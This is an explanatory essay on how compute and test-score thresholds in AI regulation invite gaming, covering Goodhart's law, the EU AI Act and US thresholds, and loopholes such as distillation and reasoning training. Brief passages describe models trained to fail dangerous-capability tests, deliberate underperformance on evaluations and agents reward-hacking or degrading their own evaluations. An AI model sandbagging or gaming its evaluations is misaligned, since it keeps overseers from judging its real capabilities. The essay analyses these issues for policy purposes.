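# Goodhart Pressure on Capability Metrics That Trigger AI Safeguards

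## How a number becomes a trigger, and why it then comes under pressure

Governments and AI companies increasingly use numerical thresholds to decide which AI models their rules apply to. Nobody can directly observe how dangerous a model is, and a rule for "dangerous models" would let each developer argue that its own model was harmless. Rule-writers therefore choose something easier to check, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the model's score on a test, and attach duties to every model above a certain value. Meeting these duties takes money and time, so developers have an incentive to stay below the threshold.

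Suppose a rule requires any company that trains a model with more than a stated amount of computation to let outside experts test the model before release and to protect it against theft. This rule is a trigger, meaning that it imposes duties on a developer when a measured quantity crosses a set value, called the threshold. The duties here, outside testing and protection against theft, are safeguards. The measured quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is a proxy, or stand-in, for the model's capacity to do harm, which is harder to measure. Other triggers use test scores as their proxy, and some combine several measures.

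Goodhart pressure is the incentive to move a number, rather than the thing it stands for, once something of value depends on the number.

### Goodhart's law

The name comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he would have expected some of this after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

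At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. His paper *Problems of monetary management* (1975) dealt with the system that the British authorities had adopted in 1971, and in the reprint Goodhart (1984) called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". He later described the sentence as a throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, so it is a law only in the sense that Murphy's law is one. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician who collected versions of the law, points to the explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. If the authorities restrain one kind of deposit, banks can offer another that serves customers just as well and falls outside the count.

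Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979) argues that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. The claim about distortion goes beyond Goodhart. In a school experiment in Texarkana, private contractors earned their fees according to pupils' gains on a test, and they taught pupils the answers to items on that test. The scores lost their value as information, and the teaching got worse. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also thought that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, but noted that an earlier critic of performance measures doubted it. The same disagreement has resurfaced over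 AI triggers.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a comment on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about an individual student. Goodhart's wording is more useful for AI triggers because it concerns a relationship between two quantities. A regulator may measure training compute perfectly, but the trigger can still fail if compute no longer correlates with danger.

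### Four ways for the relationship to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, in a setting close to that of an AI trigger. A regulator cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, so the regulator observes a proxy M and admits only cases where M is at or above a threshold c. A safeguard trigger works the other way round, because cases below c avoid the safeguards, but the same things can go wrong.

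In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise, so selecting for a high M selects partly for a high G and partly for lucky noise. If G and the noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances τ² and σ², the best estimate of G for a model that scores M is M × τ²/(τ² + σ²), or half the score when the variances are equal. For example, some of the AI models that barely pass a test of weapons knowledge got there by lucky guesses and know less than their scores suggest. Others fall just short through bad luck, which is the worse error for a safeguard. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes this as the easiest mechanism to handle. A regulator who knows how noisy the proxy is can use Bayes' rule to discount it.

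In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes cases into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A relationship between training compute and capability that held among the models of 2023 may fail for later models that gain much of their ability from long computation while answering. Discounting does not help here, because the earlier data show little sign of the change.

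In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's intervention changes the proxy without affecting the goal. If a safety agency orders developers to train their models to refuse every question on a weapons-knowledge test, the scores will fall, but the models may well retain the knowledge.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone whose goals differ from the regulator's exploits the proxy. For example, a developer that expects a high hacking score to trigger duties might train its model to fail hacking tests while keeping the skill for other uses.

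The online post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair. Random noise, or a relationship between proxy and capability that fails at the extremes, would make a trigger misfire even if every developer were honest. Both are reasons to choose proxies carefully, but neither is Goodhart pressure.

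The adversarial category includes two situations that call for different responses. In the first, which Manheim and Garrabrant link to Campbell's law, agents who already have goals of their own exploit a metric after they see which one the regulator has chosen. In the second, which they call a cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. The name comes from a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Safeguard triggers mostly fit the second situation, because before the rule no developer had any reason to care whether its training run came to slightly more or slightly less than some round number.

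El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how likely very large gaps are. Long tails favour the harmful outcome. For AI triggers, the question is therefore how often a model with an unremarkable number is far more dangerous than one would expect from that number. Unless such models are extremely rare, a rule that pushes developers towards unremarkable numbers could leave the public worse off than no rule.

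### Upward and downward pressure

Developers have reasons to push scores both up and down. Upward pressure comes mainly from publicity, because a high score on a well-known test attracts customers, investors and the press. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways a test score can become a poor measure of ability. Developers may train on public data that happen to include the test questions, report only their favourable results, or tune a model to the tastes of the people who rate its answers. Any of these can happen without an intention to deceive. For example, a company that trains on a large part of the internet will pick up test questions without trying to.

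The duties triggered by crossing a threshold give a developer reason to keep a number below it, whether by building less or by testing less thoroughly. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) compares the deliberate underperformance of AI models on tests with Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly when they detected an emissions test.

An inflated score triggers safeguards too early, so the developer pays for protections its model did not need, whereas a deflated score lets a dangerous model be released without safeguards, and the harm falls on everyone else. The upward and downward pressures on scores are also unlikely to cancel out, because they act on different tests. A company can advertise its model's programming scores while putting little effort into measuring how well the model breaks into computer systems, although the two skills overlap a good deal. Getting a model's best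 performance on a test, which testers call elicitation, takes time and skilled staff. Companies have a motive to spend these on the tests that customers read about, but not on the tests that can bring new obligations.

### Three ways to stay under a threshold

A developer who wants to avoid a trigger can change the model, change the measurement or change the rule.

A developer can change the model itself, for example by training a smaller one or removing hazardous material from the training data. This can be exactly what the rule-writers wanted. If the model scores low on weapons knowledge because it has little of that knowledge, the danger the safeguards were meant to contain is absent, and the developer has avoided the safeguards without gaming the metric.

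This holds only if the danger falls along with the number, and it may not. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes how developers might distil a small model from a large one, training the small model to imitate the large one's output. The small model can then sit below a compute threshold while inheriting much of the large model's ability. The developer has really changed the model and reported the compute honestly, but the danger may hardly have fallen. Here the proxy is at fault, because it counts operations and leaves out what the small model learned from the large one.

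People can change the measurement, by altering what they count or how, without changing the model. British hospitals manipulated a measurement when the government set a four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* draws on research by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who found that hospitals left patients queuing in ambulances until managers were sure of seeing them within four hours of admission. This started the clock later without shortening the wait. Hospitals also put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

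The equivalent dispute in AI is about which operations count toward a model's total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Suppose the threshold is 10 units of compute and an existing model took 8 to train. A new model trained from scratch with 14 units would cross the threshold. If the developer instead gives the old model 6 more units of general training, and the law treats each run separately, neither run crosses it. The result may be as capable as the model trained from scratch, but duties apply only if the law adds the 8 and 6 units together.

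Changing the rule means moving the threshold, narrowing a definition or persuading the authorities not to enforce it. Discussions of gaming tend to overlook this, perhaps because it involves the rule-maker. Goodhart noted that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or tolerate manipulation they have noticed. The temptation is stronger where a company writes its own safety policy, since the same organisation then sets the threshold and trains the model. Amending a rule can be right, as when a threshold turns out to catch harmless models and ought to rise, but it doesn't make a model any less dangerous.

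*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws a related distinction for AI agents that exploit flaws in their own evaluation. In what it calls the Goodhart regime, the agent shifts effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation covers, and the evaluator can improve matters by covering more. In the Campbell regime, the agent degrades the evaluation itself, so how much it covers depends on the agent's conduct. The paper offers the second regime as conjecture and proves nothing about it. A similar distinction may apply to companies. Extra measures might catch a developer who skimps on one test, but they are much less useful against a developer who has a say in which tests count.

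### Who stops at the line: an invented example

When costs are higher above a threshold, people have a reason to settle at or just below it, and economists call an unusual number of cases there bunching. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, reviews the many studies that use it, originally in taxation, to learn how individuals and firms respond to rules. He distinguishes kinks, where the slope of the available choices changes at the threshold, from notches, where their level jumps. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* describes the classic example, in which Emmanuel Saez used the bunching of incomes around a kink in the American income tax to estimate how strongly taxable income responds to tax rates. A trigger that imposes a fixed set of duties is a notch.

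The following figures are invented. Each 10^24 FLOP of training is worth $1m to a developer, up to the size it would choose if there were no rule. Training beyond that size adds no value, perhaps because the developer's customers have no use for a larger model. Training beyond 10 × 10^24 FLOP (10^25, a figure that also appears in European law) brings duties that cost $3m in total.

| Preferred size (10^24 FLOP) | Net value at preferred size | Net value if it stops at 10 | What the developer does |
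|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $9m, no duties | not relevant | trains 9 |
| 12 | $12m − $3m = $9m | $10m | stops at 10 |
| 13 | $13m − $3m = $10m | $10m | has no reason to prefer either |
| 14 | $14m − $3m = $11m | $10m | trains 14 and pays |
| 20 | $20m − $3m = $17m | $10m | trains 20 and pays |

The developer that would have chosen 12 loses $2m by stopping at 10 but saves $3m, so it stops. The developer that would have chosen 20 would lose $10m to save the same $3m, so it pays the $3m. Bunching should therefore appear only among developers whose preferred size is between 10 and 13. A chart of all the models would show a pile at 10, a gap from there to 13, and an unchanged distribution above that.

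The width of that range is the cost of the duties divided by the value of a unit of training. Duties of $6m would extend the range to 16, while a value of $2m per unit would shrink it to 11.5. The leading developers, who may want models many times the size of the threshold, have no reason to stop there under any of these figures. A lack of bunching among them would therefore not show that nobody adjusts to the rule.

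With a kink, the law would charge $0.5m for each unit above 10 instead of a lump sum. Every extra unit would still earn more than it cost, so nobody in the example would stop at 10.

A cluster of cases at the threshold does not prove gaming. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) uses the term boundary compliance for conduct that falls just inside the legal line, where 0 ≤ θ − r ≤ ε for a legal threshold θ, a firm's conduct of riskiness r and a small margin ε. The paper's hypothesis is that rules computers can read and check should reduce accidental breaches but also make it easier to search for the edge. More cases should then appear near the line in the signal that enforcers see, simply because that signal is more precise. Actual conduct moves towards the line only if the effect of strategic search outweighs the effect of greater clarity.

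A developer can also lower the number it reports without building a smaller model. The invented example has so far assumed that building a smaller model is the only way to avoid the duties. Now suppose a developer can spend $1m to arrange its training so that only 10 units count, however many it uses. A developer that wants 20 units nets $19m this way, against $17m if it pays for the duties. One that wants 12 nets $11m, against $10m if it stops at 10. Every developer whose preferred size is above 11 units, including frontier developers, now reports 10, and their models are as large as they would have been with no rule.

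## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

By the end of the invented example, developers train models of any size they like and arrange the work so that only part of it counts. How far real developers could do this depends on which operations the law counts. European and American lawmakers both chose to measure training compute, but they set different thresholds and counting rules.

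### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate how much compute a model will take and notify a regulator before training starts, whereas capability tests can't be run until a model exists. The early estimate is possible because large training runs need expensive computers that companies reserve in advance.

Compute also tracks capability, at least on average. Models improve predictably as they grow and learn from more data, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Training compute combines model size and data in one number. The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that the total is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) multiplied by the number of training examples. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token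 (a word or part of a word). Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) write in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that outsiders can verify training compute, and that a compute threshold lets regulators focus on the most advanced models without burdening small developers.

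The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and says that it may change its approach as the technology evolves. It wanted a measure that was easy to check because many small firms have to work out whether the rules apply to them. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, was more critical of the proxy. When he vetoed a bill with a compute threshold in September 2024, he wrote that the key question was whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks.

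### The European presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on the providers of "general-purpose" models, meaning the companies that place them on the European market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

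Article 51 of the Act adds a second threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, above which a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Providers must estimate a model's total training compute before they start pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total, since later training can push it over.

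Training compute above 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof and must meet the duties while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its own safeguards have removed the risk, because in the Commission's view such a model still poses systemic risk, which the provider has to keep managing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act. A developer that stops just short of 10^25 therefore has a good chance of avoiding the duties but no guarantee, and its chance depends on how readily the Commission designates models.

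### The American threshold at 10^26 FLOP

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used a threshold ten times higher. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government, including on the results of their safety tests. This threshold was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined more detailed conditions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

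No known model had crossed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. The order's drafters had set the threshold far above existing models, so developers could stay under it without deliberately limiting training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold.

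According to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, the first model over the threshold was xAI's Grok 3, which came out four weeks after the revocation. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size takes months to prepare and carry out, so xAI must have done much of the work while the order still applied. The duty to report evidently did not deter xAI, as the invented example would predict for a developer that wants a model trained with several times the threshold.

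State lawmakers kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, combined it with a condition on cost. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which he signed a year later, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's legislature used the same figure in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, passed in June 2025. The governor signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. Both states reserve their heavier duties for large companies.

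### What counts towards the total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Recital 111 explains that this covers activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The American order had no such list, so it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

| Compute spent on | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | California's 2025 law |
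|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the original developer | counts | unclear | counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | counts | does not count | not mentioned |
| Training the teacher of a distilled model | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Running the finished model for users | does not count | does not count | does not count |

SB 1047's rule for counting compute left an accidental gap. The bill counted fine-tuning only if the starting model had already passed 10^26. A developer could have taken a model at 9 × 10^25, trained it for a further 5 × 10^25 and ended with a larger total than many covered models, without being covered. The 2025 act closes the gap by adding the original run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer.

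The European counting rules also depend on who does the later work. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. This includes work that contractors or others do on the provider's behalf.

An unconnected company that modifies the model comes under a different test. It becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives fixed thresholds for modifiers who cannot find out the original figure: a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

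Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and later adds 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP of further training. The total reaches 1.18 × 10^25, so A must notify the Commission. If company B independently does the same further training instead, it adds 31% of the original compute. That is less than a third, so by this test B is not a provider, and A has not crossed 10^25. The same model exists, but neither company faces the presumption. The Commission's draft guidelines would have covered B, because they proposed adding the two amounts together whenever the original model fell below the systemic-risk threshold, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* describes.

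There is some protection against this. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the one-third figure is only an indicative criterion for the legal question, which is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore find a significant change at 31%. But a company that wants certainty, and its lawyers, will treat the figure as the rule.

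Distillation is harder to classify. Neither the AI Act nor the American order addressed the relationship between a small "student" model and its larger "teacher". The Commission's guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins, so the Commission interprets "model" broadly. If a provider distills a student from its own large model, the student would arguably be part of the large model's lifecycle and subject to the same duties. A student that starts with its own large pre-training run and uses the teacher only for guidance looks more like a new model with its own compute total.

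Under the text New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, however few operations its own training used. Such a rule accounts for capability that a model gains from its teacher, but applying it requires knowing what the teacher was. A developer that distils another company's model through its public interface may not know how much compute that model was trained with.

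### More capability for the same count

Careful counting is not enough, because counted compute and capability can diverge. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways this happens. A cumulative total catches one of them, the split training run described earlier, but does much less about the other three.

Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. In one set of experiments the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and Microsoft's Orca, which learned from OpenAI's models, took about a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT. Pistillo and Villalobos are most concerned about what they call an "incognito" teacher, where a developer trains a model above the threshold, never puts it on the market and sells only a student model below the threshold. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the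 market, so the teacher might escape the threshold rule. Whether the student escapes too depends on the lifecycle question above.

They propose either covering every student model whose teacher is above the threshold or dividing the threshold by ten for distilled models, which would lower it to 10^24 FLOP in Europe. The first is better. The tenfold saving is an upper estimate from experiments not designed to measure it, and a flat division would treat the student of a mediocre teacher the same as the student of the best one.

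Model expansion adds untrained parts to a trained model and then trains the enlarged version, which learns faster than a model of that size would from scratch. Studies have found that this saves between 20% and 76% of the training compute. European law would probably count the compute used in both the original training and the expansion, but not the compute saved. If expansion halved the compute needed, a developer could match a model trained from scratch with 1.8 × 10^25 operations while honestly reporting 9 × 10^24.

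The last technique moves computation from training to use. A model can spend more operations on each request, for instance by writing many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request can replace about 100 times as much training compute. By their figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses around 10^11 operations per request. With 10^14, it might perform like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, while its counted total stays at 10^24. They doubted that developers would find this worthwhile, since every request costs more to serve. That doubt now looks mistaken, because companies routinely sell "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

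Reasoning models also make training compute a less reliable measure of capability. A 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. o1-high had extra training in reasoning and spends longer on each answer. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, compared with 50%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. According to the article, spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

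These figures are uncertain because OpenAI has not published the compute, and the article's claim that o1 was built from GPT-4o is a best guess. The comparison also combines the effects of better training and longer thinking, and only the first uses training compute. Even so, a developer with a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could add a tenth more compute, accurately report 9.9 × 10^24, and perhaps gain as much as OpenAI did while staying under the EU's 10^25 threshold.

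The o1 comparison also undermines one of Pistillo and Villalobos's proposals. They wanted American law to ignore fine-tuning that uses less than 15% of the original compute, because a full cumulative rule would make regulators track thousands of trivial adjustments. They derived the figure from a scaling law in which a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. To be 95% sure of a real improvement, they required the error to fall by 2%, which takes 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144), and they rounded up. That calculation applies to additional ordinary training but not to reasoning training, which appears to improve a model far more per operation. The exemption would have covered o1's extra training.

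Europe's one-third criterion for modifiers is looser still. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, using about a fifth of the compute used for pre-training. The article reports that the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. An outside company that did the same to another developer's model would stay well below the one-third criterion.

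Other capability gains are not counted. The American count left out synthetic data, which took about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4. Reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning, take a lot of compute to build, but Epoch AI and its co-authors found that current rules do not count it. Tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which gives a model access to a programmer's files and software, add ability without any training.

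Developers adopted these methods because they work and are cheap. When the AI Act was drafted, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and the total was a reasonable guide to ability. It has since become a worse guide, an extremal Goodhart failure that would have happened without any law. Goodhart pressure could make the problem worse by giving developers near a threshold another reason to prefer methods that add little to the counted compute.

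### Have developers kept their totals down on purpose?

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argued that the European threshold encourages providers to optimise models to fall under it without making them less dangerous. There is little evidence that any provider has done so.

On 24 February 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the business professor Ethan Mollick grouped it with the first models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. Anthropic then told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick corrected the post.

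Anthropic had little reason left to keep its compute figure below a legal threshold. The executive order had been revoked five weeks earlier, and no state law had replaced it. One other federal rule used 10^26 at the time, to control exports of the files that contain a trained model, but the government withdrew it in May 2025 before companies had to comply. In the same message, Anthropic said that its future models would be much bigger, which would be an odd thing to volunteer if it was trying to stay below a threshold.

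The cost also makes the claim plausible. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 10^26 run costs about $100 million, so a cost of a few tens of millions suggests a run of a few times 10^25. Epoch AI, in its list of models above the European threshold, estimates 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. That estimate relies on Anthropic's own remarks about cost, so it does not independently confirm the claim. The whole range also lies above 10^25, so the message did not take the model out of Europe's stricter category.

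Developers may find it easier to change what they report than how they train. Casper and colleagues warn that developers can make a model look cheap by counting only the last stage of its development. A figure for one training run does always leave out the experiments that led up to it, but their example, DeepSeek-V3, does not work as told. They object that DeepSeek's reported direct costs of under $6 million left out the cost of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned. Epoch AI, however, describes R1 as a further-trained version of V3, so R1 would have come after V3. DeepSeek also had a reason unrelated to regulation to report a low cost, since it makes a developer look efficient.

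Industry has also tried to influence the counting method. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI developers, published guidance that recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out repeated computations and abandoned branches of a project. Casper and colleagues argue that this would let developers drop substantial parts of their work from the total. They propose counting everything a project uses, except free resources that others have published and activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society. Under the first exception, a developer could publish its own half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero, so they suggest that regulators count anything the same developer released within about six months before the project began.

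Bunching of models just below a threshold would be better evidence than any of these cases. Nobody appears to have measured it at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and outsiders would find that very hard to do.

The main obstacle is that many developers do not disclose their training compute. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's test scores, using the relationship between scores and compute among models with known totals. When Epoch AI withheld known totals to test the method, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be estimated at anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. The method's estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put it over the European threshold, but the model was actually trained with 7.9 × 10^24.

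Estimating training compute from test scores has a worse problem than noise. If a developer does what the critics fear and gets unusual ability out of a modest total of counted compute, the high scores will produce a large estimate. The method would move exactly the models of interest from just below the threshold to well above it, and any bunching would vanish from the estimates.

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believed to be above 10^25 by mid-2025 and gives numerical estimates for 25 of them. Six of those estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold. This is mildly reassuring, because a developer trying to avoid the threshold would stay under it, but the list excludes models below the threshold. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it thinks are below but cannot confidently rule out. Most of these models also appeared before the European duties began to apply in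 August 2025, when their developers had less reason to avoid the threshold.

The Commission is better placed to detect bunching below the threshold. Notifications give it fairly precise compute totals for models above 10^25 FLOP, where bunching would leave a gap, and its AI Office can ask providers for the documentation of smaller models. But there are perhaps only a few dozen relevant models a year, so a pattern might take some time to appear even in perfect data.

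### The dispute over raising the European threshold

The documented pressure has been to change the rule. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), identifies the company behind the paper as Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, which sent it to the economics ministry on 23 June 2025.

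Microsoft argued that the 10^25 threshold had become too blunt and covered less capable models than the law intended. It also asked the Commission to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, saying that much of this data never reaches the final training set and that developers cannot isolate the compute behind the part that does. Developers do face that difficulty, but an estimate with a stated method, which the Commission already accepts for total compute, would solve most of the problem. Excluding this compute would exempt one of the main ways of transferring ability from a stronger model to a weaker one.

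A third request concerned the draft rule that would have added a modifier's compute to the original model's. Microsoft warned that companies might avoid minor safety modifications to stay below the threshold, so the threshold could make models less safe. This was a prediction, not a report of something Microsoft had seen. Recital 111 partly addresses the concern because it counts compute used for activities intended to enhance capabilities, and training a model to refuse criminal requests is not obviously one of them. Casper and colleagues would explicitly exempt safety work and make developers justify each use of the exemption in a report that auditors can check, since a company could label ordinary training as safety work.

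Microsoft's paper also proposed capability tests as an optional alternative to compute. It called direct evaluation the best measure of a model, which is hard to dispute. But if the tests are optional, a provider has an incentive to choose whichever measure leaves its model outside the rules.

The journalist Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had also pushed for a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local firms. Epoch AI estimates that the French developer Mistral used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train Mistral Large and about 2.1 × 10^25 to train Mistral Large 2, so a tenfold increase would put both models below the threshold. People with no such interest in helping local firms also supported a revision, among them Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher known for his warnings about AI's dangers.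 He and other experts wanted it paired with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

The case for raising the Act's 10^25 threshold does not depend on its supporters' motives. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission says this level will change over time, and a fixed threshold cannot keep up with it. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI counted 33 about half a year later. Many of them were no longer near the frontier.

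Raising the threshold once, to 10^26, would not answer the complaint for long, however. In Epoch AI's central projection, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about eighteen months. By mid-2025, only two models on Epoch AI's list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, though eight others had no estimate. The projection puts about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in the cautious scenario and 80 in the aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030.

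Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it has to rise as they use more compute. If it is meant to identify models able to do a certain amount of damage, it should fall as training methods improve, because a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023. The Act's definition fits the first purpose better, but the Commission could amend the threshold to serve either, since it may take account of both better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

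The Commission can make the change alone, through a delegated act, and it planned to brief member states in September 2025. On 9 April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update. Enforcement was then four months away, and he expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

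## Export limits on AI chips and the chips designed to fit under them

The European threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP since the AI Act entered into force, so nobody has seen how developers respond when it changes. The American limits on selling AI chips to China have changed several times since 2022. NVIDIA, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models, made chips specifically to fit under the first two versions. The evidence of how companies respond is also much better than for training compute, because the limits and the chips' specifications are both public.

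The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that licenses exports, sets the limits. It justified them in its first general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on the grounds that China was using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. A company needs a licence to export a chip above the limits, and the Bureau said it would review most applications with a "presumption of denial". A company whose chip crossed the threshold therefore lost nearly all its Chinese sales of that chip, a far heavier penalty than the duties in the AI Act.

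### October 2022: processing performance and interconnect

The first limits came in a private notice on 26 August 2022, when the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the A100, then its main AI chip, or the A100's forthcoming successor, the H100. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* quotes the company's filing, which says the requirement also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. NVIDIA warned investors that about $400 million of Chinese sales was at risk if customers did not want its alternative products, finanzen.at reported. These may have been weaker chips it already sold rather than new designs.

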